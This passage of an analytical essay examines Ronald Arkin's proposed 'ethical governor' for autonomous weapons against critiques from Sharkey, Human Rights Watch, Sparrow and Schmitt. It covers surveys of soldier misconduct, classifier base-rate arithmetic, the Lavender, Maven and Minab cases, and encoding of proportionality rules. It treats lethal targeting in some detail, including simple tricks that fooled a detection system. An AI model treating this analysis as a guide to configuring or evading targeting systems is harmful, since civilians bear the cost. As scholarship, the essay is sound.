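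The published figures don't entirely agree either. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, report from the same survey that 173 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 13%, had damaged property unnecessarily. Those soldiers alone make up almost 10% of all 1,767 respondents, so the official figure of about 10% could be right only if hardly any marines had done the same. The paper also found that 44% of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas the figure Arkin copied implies 55%. In both cases the official figure makes the troops look better.

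### When soldiers behave badly, and when they improve

The surveys are better evidence about the conditions in which soldiers misbehave. In 2006, angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. Warner and colleagues later found that exposure to combat predicted mistreatment, but that post-traumatic stress disorder did not after they controlled for combat. Each extra point on their 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7%, so ten extra points would roughly double them. This fits Arkin's third reason very well, because a week under fire does not make a robot angrier.

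But Arkin also concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The results from one brigade in Iraq make that look too pessimistic. In the winter of 2007–08, its officers led their troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion about ethical problems, using clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers who answered an anonymous survey before the training with a separate sample of 421 about three months after it:

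| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't assign soldiers to the training at random, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the second group had seen somewhat more combat, and soldiers elsewhere in Iraq tended to behave worse the longer they stayed, so one would have expected the numbers to rise.

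Even an effect half as large would matter for Arkin's comparison, because he needs robots to behave better than soldiers, and soldiers can improve. Sharkey would spend the money on people instead. He wants armies to find out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, then train and monitor them better and hold them more responsible for what they do.

### Mercy and mutiny

Human Rights Watch concedes that the argument about fear and anger has "some merit", but replies that emotion also stops people from killing. In its example, a robot might shoot a child who points a gun, perhaps lawfully, while a soldier might think of his or her own children, hold fire and try to capture the child or advance another way.

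The soldier in this example does better than the law requires, whereas Arkin promises only that robots will break the law less often. Robots could therefore commit fewer crimes than soldiers and still kill more people they could have spared.

Some of Arkin's evidence suggests that this kind of restraint is common. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned Marshall's methods. Arkin uses the figure to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but if it is roughly right, many people survived the war because someone who could lawfully have shot them did not. Human Rights Watch quotes the researcher Armin Krishnan, who calls the inhibition against killing one of the greatest restraints on cruelty in war.

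A defender of Arkin could answer that a robot is freer than a soldier to spare the child, because it doesn't matter if the child shoots the robot. A commander could prohibit robots from firing at children and accept the loss of a few machines. I expect many armies would be willing to do this, but the rule would work only if somebody had thought of the case beforehand and the robot could recognise a child, whereas a merciful soldier needs no such instruction. It is hard to know how often soldiers show mercy, because reports rarely record decisions not to fire.

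Human Rights Watch's second example is a leader who orders troops to fire on their own people. Even hardened troops may turn on such a leader, but an autocrat with an army of robots would not have to worry about that. In principle, Arkin's governor could refuse an order that frightened conscripts would obey. But the autocrat's government would own the robots and hold both keys to the lock on the governor's permanent rules, so the lock would guard only against a rogue operator. Rulers also often shoot protesters in peacetime, when the laws of war don't apply.

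Soldiers do not reliably refuse orders to kill civilians, as the history of genocide shows. But a ruler can't be sure in advance that they will obey, and that uncertainty is a restraint. Human Rights Watch has a much stronger argument on this point.

### Can a machine be humane?

Arkin has written that robots can be "more humane in the battlefield than humans". Sharkey thinks this makes no sense because a machine has no kindness or mercy to show, though people can use one humanely.

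He borrows an idea from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, who warned that programmers mislead others, and above all themselves, when they give part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND". McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the routine "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone would still believe that it understood something.

Sharkey applies this test to the ethical adaptor, which works alongside the governor. If Arkin had called its guilt variable a "weapons disabler", few readers would imagine that the robot knew it had done wrong. Arkin also argues that a robot shows compassion when it strictly follows the laws of war. Sharkey compares this to calling his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

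His main example is a care home whose owner saves money by turning down the heating, and elderly residents get hypothermia as a result. The authorities force the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The people who required the thermostat made a moral decision, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or call it wicked if someone changed the setting.

Sharkey is right about the words, but the example also supports Arkin, because the residents are warmer than they were under the owner's control. Arkin can restate his thesis without moral terms, as the claim that military operations would unlawfully kill fewer civilians if they used governed robots in place of soldiers. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, also prioritize the outcome. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, they warn against blocking machines that "would, if successful,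 reduce actual harms to civilians".

The plainer wording does make it more obvious what Arkin still has to prove. People trust a thermostat because it measures the temperature it controls and anyone can check it with a thermometer, but no sensor measures whether somebody is a civilian. Sharkey fears that politicians and generals who hear about robots with guilt and compassion will overlook this problem. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners distracts from writing good rules of engagement and making sure that people use the machines ethically.

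### A soldier with the same software

Arkin compares his robot with an unaided soldier, but soldiers can use software too. The US military already has a program known as "bugsplat" that helps people choose weapons and aim points that reduce collateral damage. If the governor's checks worked, an army could build them into a soldier's weapon or a remote-controlled robot, which would then fire only if a person decided to shoot and the shot passed the checks.

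Most of Arkin's six reasons apply at least partly to these alternatives:

| Arkin's reason | Soldier with the software | Remote-controlled robot with the software | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need for self-protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better sensors | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| No fear or anger | No | Less fear, but anger remains possible | Yes |
| No "scenario fulfillment" | Partly, if the software flags contradictions | Partly, if the software flags contradictions | Yes, unless people supply a false picture |
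| Faster use of information | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring of comrades | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two checks can also be much safer than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier would wrongly fire at 5% of the protected people they meet, and that the software would wrongly permit 5% of such attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would err together in only 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for the robot alone.

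In practice the mistakes of the person and the software would be related, because both would often be looking at the same poor image. People also tend to defer to machines. Human Rights Watch calls this "automation bias" when discussing American guns that shoot down incoming rockets, where the operator has about half a second to overrule the computer and few dare to. A soldier who trusted the software too much would stop being a second check. Human Rights Watch is criticizing automated weapons, but the criticism also applies to soldiers assisted by software.

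Arkin also responds by quoting a prediction that future weapons will be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Waiting for a human decision could then mean losing the fight. He also doubts that distance makes people more careful. Drone operators in Nevada face no danger, but he worries about "numbed killing" by people who never see their victims up close, and he cites 2010 reports that faulted a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

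These points are fair, but they support autonomy mainly where speed or broken communications prevent a human from deciding. In slower operations, such as searching a building, Arkin would need to show that removing the person does more good than adding the software.

### Killing as policy

Anger explains only some of the killing of civilians. Arkin himself lists twelve reasons for it, taken from Hugo Slim's work on the subject. The list includes revenge and recklessness, but also reasons that leaders often act on calmly, such as genocide, punishing populations to make them comply, strategic usefulness, and removing people who might fight later.

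Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody needs to build it in. But a robot can carry out a policy without the thinking behind it. People draw the kill zones, write the orders to attack and enter the number for military necessity. Arkin notes that American commanders in Vietnam regarded the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic". Commanders with the same attitude could configure the robots.

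The governor might still prevent some crimes by officers in the middle of the chain of command, who don't control the software. Arkin lists pressure to produce a high body count as a cause of war crimes. An officer under that pressure can bully young soldiers into a massacre, but could not so easily make a robot break permanent rules that the officer had no authority to change. But the governor could prevent few crimes by people who control the software. Arkin doesn't estimate what share of civilian deaths each group causes, so even a perfect governor might save far fewer people than his evidence about angry soldiers suggests.

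### A fair test

Sharkey points out that bad behavior by some soldiers does not show that machines would behave better. Researchers would have to measure both in the same situations. A useful trial would compare ordinary soldiers, soldiers with recent ethics training, people whose weapons carried the software, and autonomous robots. Each group would face the same mix of fighters, civilians, people trying to surrender and people trying to deceive them. Military lawyers would then judge each shot without knowing who or what had fired it.

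The researchers would also need to count the lawful targets that escaped, since a robot that never fired would have a perfect record with civilians. They would need to record the people soldiers spared but could lawfully have shot, a measure on which Human Rights Watch would expect humans to do better.

Such a trial would have to be large. If a robot gets through *n* independent encounters without an unlawful shot, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that it fires unlawfully in less than about 3/*n* of encounters. They would need around 3,000 faultless encounters to show that the rate was under 1 in 1,000, and many more for each new kind of mission.

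Robots and soldiers could be compared in a simulator, but both would behave better there than in battle. Soldiers who know that nobody can kill them have less to fear, and robots receive cleaner data than a real battlefield provides. Records from real operations would avoid both problems, but armies would probably give robots the easier missions at first, which would skew the comparison. The records would also be less complete for soldiers. A robot could log every shot, whereas a soldier's crime often comes to light only if a comrade reports it, and most of the marines in the 2006 survey did not agree that they would. An army that didn't correct for this could conclude that its robots were worse than its soldiers when they were better.

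## Can a machine tell who may lawfully be attacked?

A trial like that would depend above all on telling fighters from everyone else. The ethical governor leaves this task to separate perception software, which supplies the certainty, λ, that the governor compares with its threshold, τ. The governor's designers called accurate recognition "a major assumption" of their research, though they believed it would eventually become possible despite the fog of war.

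Anderson and Waxman presented Arkin's governor as one of the most ambitious attempts to write algorithms for distinction. Sharkey answers that Arkin was not doing research on distinction, only suggesting that machines would manage it one day, and complains that they and others who cite Arkin overlook this.

### What robots lacked in 2012

Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from lawful targets: adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write down, and awareness of context.

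Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors could show that something was a human being, he wrote, but not much more. British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. According to *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016), a drone hunting for armed men would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving, in all sorts of light and from many angles. It would also have to find the unarmed people nearby, including children, to estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger.

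A programmer has to specify every element of a procedure, but the law doesn't define a civilian in enough detail to do that. According to Sharkey, the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian negatively, as someone who is not a combatant. Article 50 of the Protocol adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The governor implements a version of this rule with the threshold τ. But the treaty doesn't quantify how much doubt is enough, so whoever sets τ before the mission has to choose a number.

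Context matters because carrying a weapon does not make someone a fighter. Sparrow points out that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and that children may be climbing on an old tank in a playground. The radar-hunting Harpy can check a radar signal against its database to see whether the radar is friendly, but Sharkey notes that it cannot tell whether the radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

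The point about definitions has weakened the most over time, because programmers now train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures of cats instead of writing down what a cat looks like. They could do the same with soldiers and civilians. But somebody has to label the pictures first, and the right label often depends on facts the pictures don't show, such as whom a person works for or where a truck is going.

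### Conduct and intention

When two uniformed armies fight, most lawful targets can be identified by their appearance. In the counterinsurgencies that Human Rights Watch had in mind, fighters dress like civilians, so an army has to identify them by what they do. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, but there is no consensus on exactly what counts as direct participation.

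Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities when an act is likely to cause serious enough harm, would cause it directly, and has the purpose of helping one side at the other's expense. Driving ammunition to a gun position at the front almost certainly qualifies, but driving the same ammunition from the factory to a port does not, even though a camera above the road would record the same truck in both cases.

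Human Rights Watch relies on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who write that when an army cannot assume everyone present is a combatant, identifying combatants "frequently requires the attribution of intention". They add that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict what people will feel or do. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

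The example is good, but the explanation is doubtful. Sharing someone's feelings is one way to predict what they will do, but a vet can tell that a dog is about to bite without feeling what the dog feels. The ICRC's guidance also concerns the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person who commits it. A robot would need to recognise that the guns are toys, that the mother is running towards the children and that she is shouting to warn them, but it would not need to share her fear. This is difficult, but it is a problem of perception and knowledge about how people behave, and engineers can make progress on both.

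Combatants who have surrendered or been injured are also hard to identify. Human Rights Watch imagines a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may only have been knocked over by the blast, may be faking an injury, may be lightly wounded and easy to capture, or may be too badly hurt to be a threat. Sparrow adds that an unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush, and that a warship can lose its guns but keep the same radar profile. He considers having combatants carry a "surrender beacon", but an unconscious soldier could not switch one on. Soldiers also get these cases wrong, but they can shout an order and see how the person responds. A robot with a loudspeaker could do this too, though a missile could not.

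### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly civilians

Even good recognition software would do badly where almost everyone is a civilian. In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians would flag 19 of the fighters, but it would also flag 49 of the 980 civilians. Civilians would therefore make up 72% of the people it flags as fighters.

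The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere (all the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Fighters | Civilians | Accuracy on civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 20 | 980 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Village, better classifier | 20 | 980 | 99.9% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Town, better classifier | 20 | 9,980 | 99.9% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
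| Test range | 500 | 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| Front line | 980 | 20 | 95% | 931 | 1 | 0.1% |

Raising the accuracy on civilians to 99.9% almost solves the problem in the village. But in a town ten times as big that also has 20 fighters, a third of the people the improved classifier flags are civilians. It is therefore hard to judge the danger to civilians from an accuracy figure without knowing how many civilians are around. The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters.

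The governor can protect civilians only if λ is a calibrated probability. This means that, out of every 100 people to whom the software gives a λ of 0.95, about 95 really are fighters. On the test range, the 95% classifier would meet this standard, because 95% of the people it flags there are fighters. For other places, Bayes' rule gives the correct value:

λ = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of the population who are fighters, *s* is the chance that the software flags a fighter, and *f* is the chance that it flags a civilian. In the village, *p* is 0.02, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05, so λ should be 0.28.

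If the software kept reporting 0.95, a governor with τ set at 0.9 would treat all 68 people as properly identified. With the correct value of 0.28, it would hold fire on all of them, including the 19 fighters. To calibrate λ, the army would have to know roughly how many fighters are in the village, which may be what it is trying to find out.

Some designers would have the robot ask a person whenever it is unsure. Sparrow objects that if we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to identify the unreliable ones either. This is a little too strong when applied to recognition, because a machine can be unsure and still estimate accurately how likely it is to be wrong. A weather forecaster, for example, can be unsure about most days, yet it may still rain on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. But the forecaster has years of records from the same place, whereas an army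 may send its robot somewhere very different from where it was tested.

Arkin's point that a robot can wait helps here, because the robot could check everyone in the village twice and flag only those identified as fighters both times. If the errors in the two checks were independent, it would flag 18 fighters and only two or three civilians. But a farmer's hoe that resembled a rifle from every angle could cause the same error in both checks.

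Repeated checks can make a mistaken attack on a civilian more likely if the software acts on any single match. If each check has a 1% chance of error, 100 independent checks of the same civilian have a 63% chance of producing at least one false match.

### What machines could recognise by late 2026

In November 2026, Google researchers published a test of this kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 elementary questions, in groups of four close variants, to 18 AI models. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped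 much less with pictures than with text.

The same five models scored 100% when given several chances at each group of questions, so they could answer correctly but did not do so reliably. This is mildly encouraging if a robot checks a person more than once, because a second check can catch occasional lapses.

The errors in another November test were more persistent. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each accepted only after three people had independently answered it correctly. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of the questions at least once in three tries and failed the rest every time. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, which is a bad sign for a robot that must estimate how many civilians are near a target.

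Both tests make the models look worse than they would on ordinary pictures, because the designers selected questions that models had found hard. Su and colleagues also tested no models from Google or Anthropic. The field is moving quickly, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam within six months. An army would also probably use software trained for a narrow military task, not a general-purpose model. Still, a system with an excellent average score can make mistakes that hardly any person would make, and an army that looked only at the average would not discover them.

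Weather, smoke and camouflage make targets harder to identify on a battlefield. Some of the few public military figures on accuracy concern the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir Technologies built for the Pentagon. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts its accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures are old for a fast-moving field. They also don't show how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, the error that matters most for distinction.

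Very simple tricks can deceive a machine. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers trained a system to detect marines walking around. They then challenged eight marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. Newer software would probably do better, but the marines succeeded by moving or disguising themselves in ways the training had not covered, and an enemy can always try something else it has not covered.

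In 2012 Sharkey, one of the critics, thought that some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, might arrive within fifty years. It arrived in less than fifteen, and general-purpose models now answer questions about photographs of almost anything. He also suspected that human-level discrimination with common-sense reasoning "may be computationally intractable", but added in a footnote that an unforeseen development could change his mind.

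Human Rights Watch quoted a source that called AI with general human reasoning "still unattainable". In 2016 Sparrow also found it hard to imagine a computer recognising the wounded without such intelligence. Neither view is now a good reason to think the problem can't be solved, because a current model could easily explain why nobody should shoot if it were given a written description of the mother and the toy guns.

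Sharkey's narrower claim, that armies could not rely on machines to apply distinction as well as soldiers do, has held up better. Machines now struggle less with reasoning about a scene than with correctly identifying what is in it every time, when the enemy is trying to prevent this.

### Recognition in recent wars

In its final report of March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya described how forces of the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating troops in 2020. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons involved, and said that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. Commentators often cite this as the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon, but the report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself or killed anyone. The head of the company that makes the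 drone said that it attacks only when an operator presses the button.

Israel's Lavender is software for choosing targets, not a weapon, and it uses data about people instead of pictures of them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names suggested that it had identified 90% of them correctly. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Even a correct match showed only a link to an armed group, which may not be enough to make someone a lawful target.

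People still approved the strikes, but one officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denies using AI to identify militants, and says analysts must examine each target independently.

On many Ukrainian drones, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming could break the radio link. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the Russians camouflage them. Missing a hidden vehicle harms no civilian, but it gives the army a reason to lower τ, the certainty required before an attack, which would put more civilians at risk.

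The most disputed case is a strike in which people supplied the coordinates. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children under 12. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

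An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but with a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, says satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years.

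Maven's contribution is less clear. The system combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and uses Anthropic's model Claude to help rank targets. It helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The American commander in the region says humans kept the final authority over what to attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision at Minab. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

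Whether a person or a machine picked the target, the ethical governor would probably not have prevented the attack on the school. Its mission orders and outside intelligence would have described the school as a military facility, so no prohibition would have applied. But software that compared recent satellite images with older ones might have found the playground. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than analysts can. That is a good reason to give targeting staff better software, but it does not show that a weapon should attack without asking them.

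### Places without civilians

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks that Human Rights Watch confused two legal questions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), he distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from the unlawful use of lawful weapons. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert.

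Schmitt writes that "not every battlespace contains civilians." A weapon that could not distinguish civilians from military targets at all might therefore be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Similarly, a mediocre classifier does little harm on the invented front line in the table because there are few civilians there to misidentify.

Schmitt also doubts that a human eye is much of a safeguard. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by sight, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes destroyed the Iranian airliner, the ship's computers correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt notes that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries. He argues that if this deception made a weapon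 illegal, enemies would pose as civilians more often to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that autonomous weapons can never satisfy the rule of distinction. Sparrow, who supports a ban for other reasons, accepts much of the argument. He thinks robots could reliably recognise military targets in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on air defences or artillery, and might do so better than people. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly says that designers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful uses, citing the guns that defend warships against missiles as an example.

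But Sparrow thinks problems remain even in an empty area. A weapon may correctly identify a warship and still fail to detect that the crew has surrendered or is too busy keeping the ship afloat to fight. He also expects that using robots against insurgents or infantry in cities will remain unethical for the foreseeable future.

Schmitt's reply also relies on people for much of the work of distinction. They have to establish that the desert is empty and will stay empty until the weapon has finished. The records on Minab were years out of date, and a family can drive into a kill zone in minutes. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets would attack their car as readily as a tank.

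The reply also does not cover much of what Arkin proposed. The narrow missions he described to Weng, clearing a building and countering snipers, often take place where people live. There, the robot would have to tell fighters from civilians by itself.

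## Can the judgements the law requires be written as rules?

Even a robot that could identify everyone and everything around it without error would still have to decide whether an attack was lawful, which often depends on how much civilian harm is too much. Arkin's governor represents the law as a list of conditions that are either true or false. His critics doubt that the limit on civilian harm can be written that way.

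### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The lawmaker who sets a speed limit has already decided what is too fast, while a duty of reasonable care leaves that decision to the driver and, after an accident, to a judge.

The ban on attacking hospitals is close to a rule, unlike the ban on "excessive" civilian harm, which is a standard, but it still includes a standard. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, a civilian hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, but only after a warning that sets "a reasonable time limit" where appropriate. A programmer would have to decide how much time is reasonable when, for example, the patients cannot walk.

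"Excessive" is even harder to write as a rule. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that the word has no meaning in the abstract and that attackers can apply it only to a particular situation. They must also weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they expect, not the actual results. An attack that kills many civilians can therefore be lawful if the expected advantage was great enough.

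The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to apply this standard. In 2000 a committee advising its prosecutor reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and admitted, in a passage Wagner quotes, that nobody can easily weigh innocent lives against the capture of an objective. The committee suggested using the values of a "reasonable military commander". It expected commanders to disagree in close cases but agree in many clear ones. In 2003 the tribunal's judges convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

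This test gives a programmer a way to review a decision but no formula for making one. However, reasonable commanders can reach different answers, so a machine would only have to stay within the range that reasonable people accept, rather than find a single correct answer.

### Choosing a bomb and choosing to bomb

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard problem. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least collateral damage once somebody has decided to attack. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all. In his example, 200 children are in a school near the target. Good software might pick a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200, but that choice does not show that the target was worth the lives of 50 children.

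The governor computes an answer to the easy problem, though not always the best one. Its answer to the hard problem comes from the designers who filled in the necessity table and the person who assigns each target its number.

The table also departs from the law at the top of the scale. At level 5 it permits "high" collateral damage, and unless the designers cap that category, 50 deaths and 5,000 deaths would both be acceptable. The treaty has no such exemption for very important targets. A cap would be easy to add, but somebody would have to decide how many deaths it should allow.

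Sharkey slightly overstates how hard the problem is. He asks, for example, whether a strike might hinder the campaign by upsetting the local population. A good general would ask this too, but the treaty requires civilian harm to be weighed only against the "concrete and direct" military advantage. A robot could therefore comply with the law without much skill in strategy, but it would still need some way to compare a military gain, such as a destroyed convoy, with civilian deaths.

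### A cemetery in code and in law

The governor's landmark constraint forbids attacks on any target near cultural property. It has just two conditions, so it ought to be easier to encode than proportionality. Its written description closely follows Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which requires attackers to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art and science "as far as possible" and only if the enemy is not using them for military purposes. The encoded version omits both qualifications.

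Later treaties also contain exceptions. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I forbids acts of hostility directed against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of the heritage of peoples. The 1954 Hague Convention protects cultural property but lets a state waive that protection where military necessity "imperatively" requires it. A stricter 1999 protocol to that convention, which the United States has not joined, allows an attack only if the property has become a military objective through its function and the attacker has no feasible alternative that offers a similar advantage.

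A few cases show where the code and the law differ:

| Situation | The law | The landmark constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers stand beside a historic church but are not using it | An attack on the soldiers may be lawful if the expected harm, including damage to the church, is not excessive | Forbids the attack |
| Snipers fire from the church tower | An attack on the tower may be lawful if there is no feasible alternative | Forbids the attack |
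| Soldiers attend a funeral in an ordinary cemetery | An attack may be lawful, since the cemetery is probably a civilian site without special cultural protection | Forbids the attack, because the software classes cemeteries as landmarks |
| A convoy stops beside a shrine that is missing from the robot's map | The attacker must take feasible steps to find out what is there | Has no effect unless the sensors recognise the shrine |
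| The robot takes cover behind a protected monastery | Article 53 forbids using the monastery to support the military effort | Has no effect, because it applies only to firing |

In the first three cases, the code is stricter than the law. This is legal, and armies often impose such limits on themselves in their rules of engagement. But an enemy that discovered the constraint could shield its convoys by parking them beside churches. In the last two cases, the code gives less protection than the law requires, though a fuller set of constraints could cover the monastery.

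A programmer could easily add the missing exception:

```
Forbid the attack IF
    the target is near a cultural landmark
    AND NOT (the landmark has become a military objective
             through its function
             AND no feasible alternative offers
             a similar military advantage)
```

The logic is simple, but the governor needs a true or false value for each condition. To set the last value, somebody has to decide which alternatives are feasible and which advantages are similar. The programmer has moved that judgement from the rule to its inputs. Almost any legal standard can be written into the governor this way, as long as something else has already applied the standard.

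One argument for leaving the exception out is that the governor's cruder rule would have spared the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy. Allied bombers destroyed the abbey in February 1944 because commanders suspected that German troops were using it. The Germans had stayed out of the building, and the bombs killed civilians sheltering there.

### Conflicting rules and unforeseen cases

Arkin knows about these problems. In his 2017 paper for UNODA, he lists four difficulties that researchers widely acknowledge in programming machines to follow ethical codes:

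1. The principles are abstract.
2. Their conditions are imprecise, and can mean different things in different contexts.
3. The actions they call for are vague, so a machine may know that a rule applies without knowing what to do.
4. They often conflict, and it may not be clear which should prevail.

The duty to take "feasible" precautions illustrates the first three. A robot programmed with this duty would still need to work out whether to circle again, call for another drone or wait for dark. Arkin notes that working on war spares engineers from choosing among rival moral philosophies. He regards just war theory as the agreed basis for ethical conduct in battle.

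On the fourth difficulty, Sharkey objects that the governor has no method for resolving conflicts between laws in new situations. This objection is too harsh where the laws only forbid attacks. Two prohibitions on firing cannot conflict, because a robot that holds its fire obeys both.

Conflicts arise when holding fire would also lead to deaths. If a gunman approaches through a crowd towards a clinic that a robot is guarding, a prohibition on shooting into the crowd leaves the patients unprotected. A less obvious conflict arises in the convoy scenario, where the governor rejected every bomb position that would damage the hospital, then accepted one that might kill the people in the taxi. On the usual reading, the law forbids making a hospital the object of an attack, but treats incidental damage to it as one of the harms weighed in judging proportionality. A commander might therefore choose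 to crack the wall of an empty hospital storeroom and spare the taxi. The governor could not make that choice, because its prohibitions always take priority over its estimate of casualties.

Unforeseen cases raise what AI researchers call the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a technical difficulty in logic: a program that reasons about an action has to be told what the action changes and also everything it leaves the same. Philosophers later used the name for the broader puzzle of how anyone picks out the few relevant facts from countless others.

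The governor avoids part of the technical problem by rebuilding its list of facts before every shot. The broader problem remains, because the governor can use only the kinds of fact that its designers thought of. Suppose a bomb lands a safe distance from a hospital but cuts the power line to its ventilators. The governor estimates harm by drawing circles around the point of impact, so it would miss the harm to the patients, who are outside all of them. A programmer could add conditions about power lines, water mains and the dam upstream, but there would always be another case. A human planner might also overlook the ventilators, but once somebody mentioned them, the planner would see why they mattered without needing a new rule.

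Arkin's answer is to keep the mission narrow, so that fewer surprises are possible. This helps more at sea or in the desert than in a building full of people, where a robot may not detect anything unusual and so may not hold its fire.

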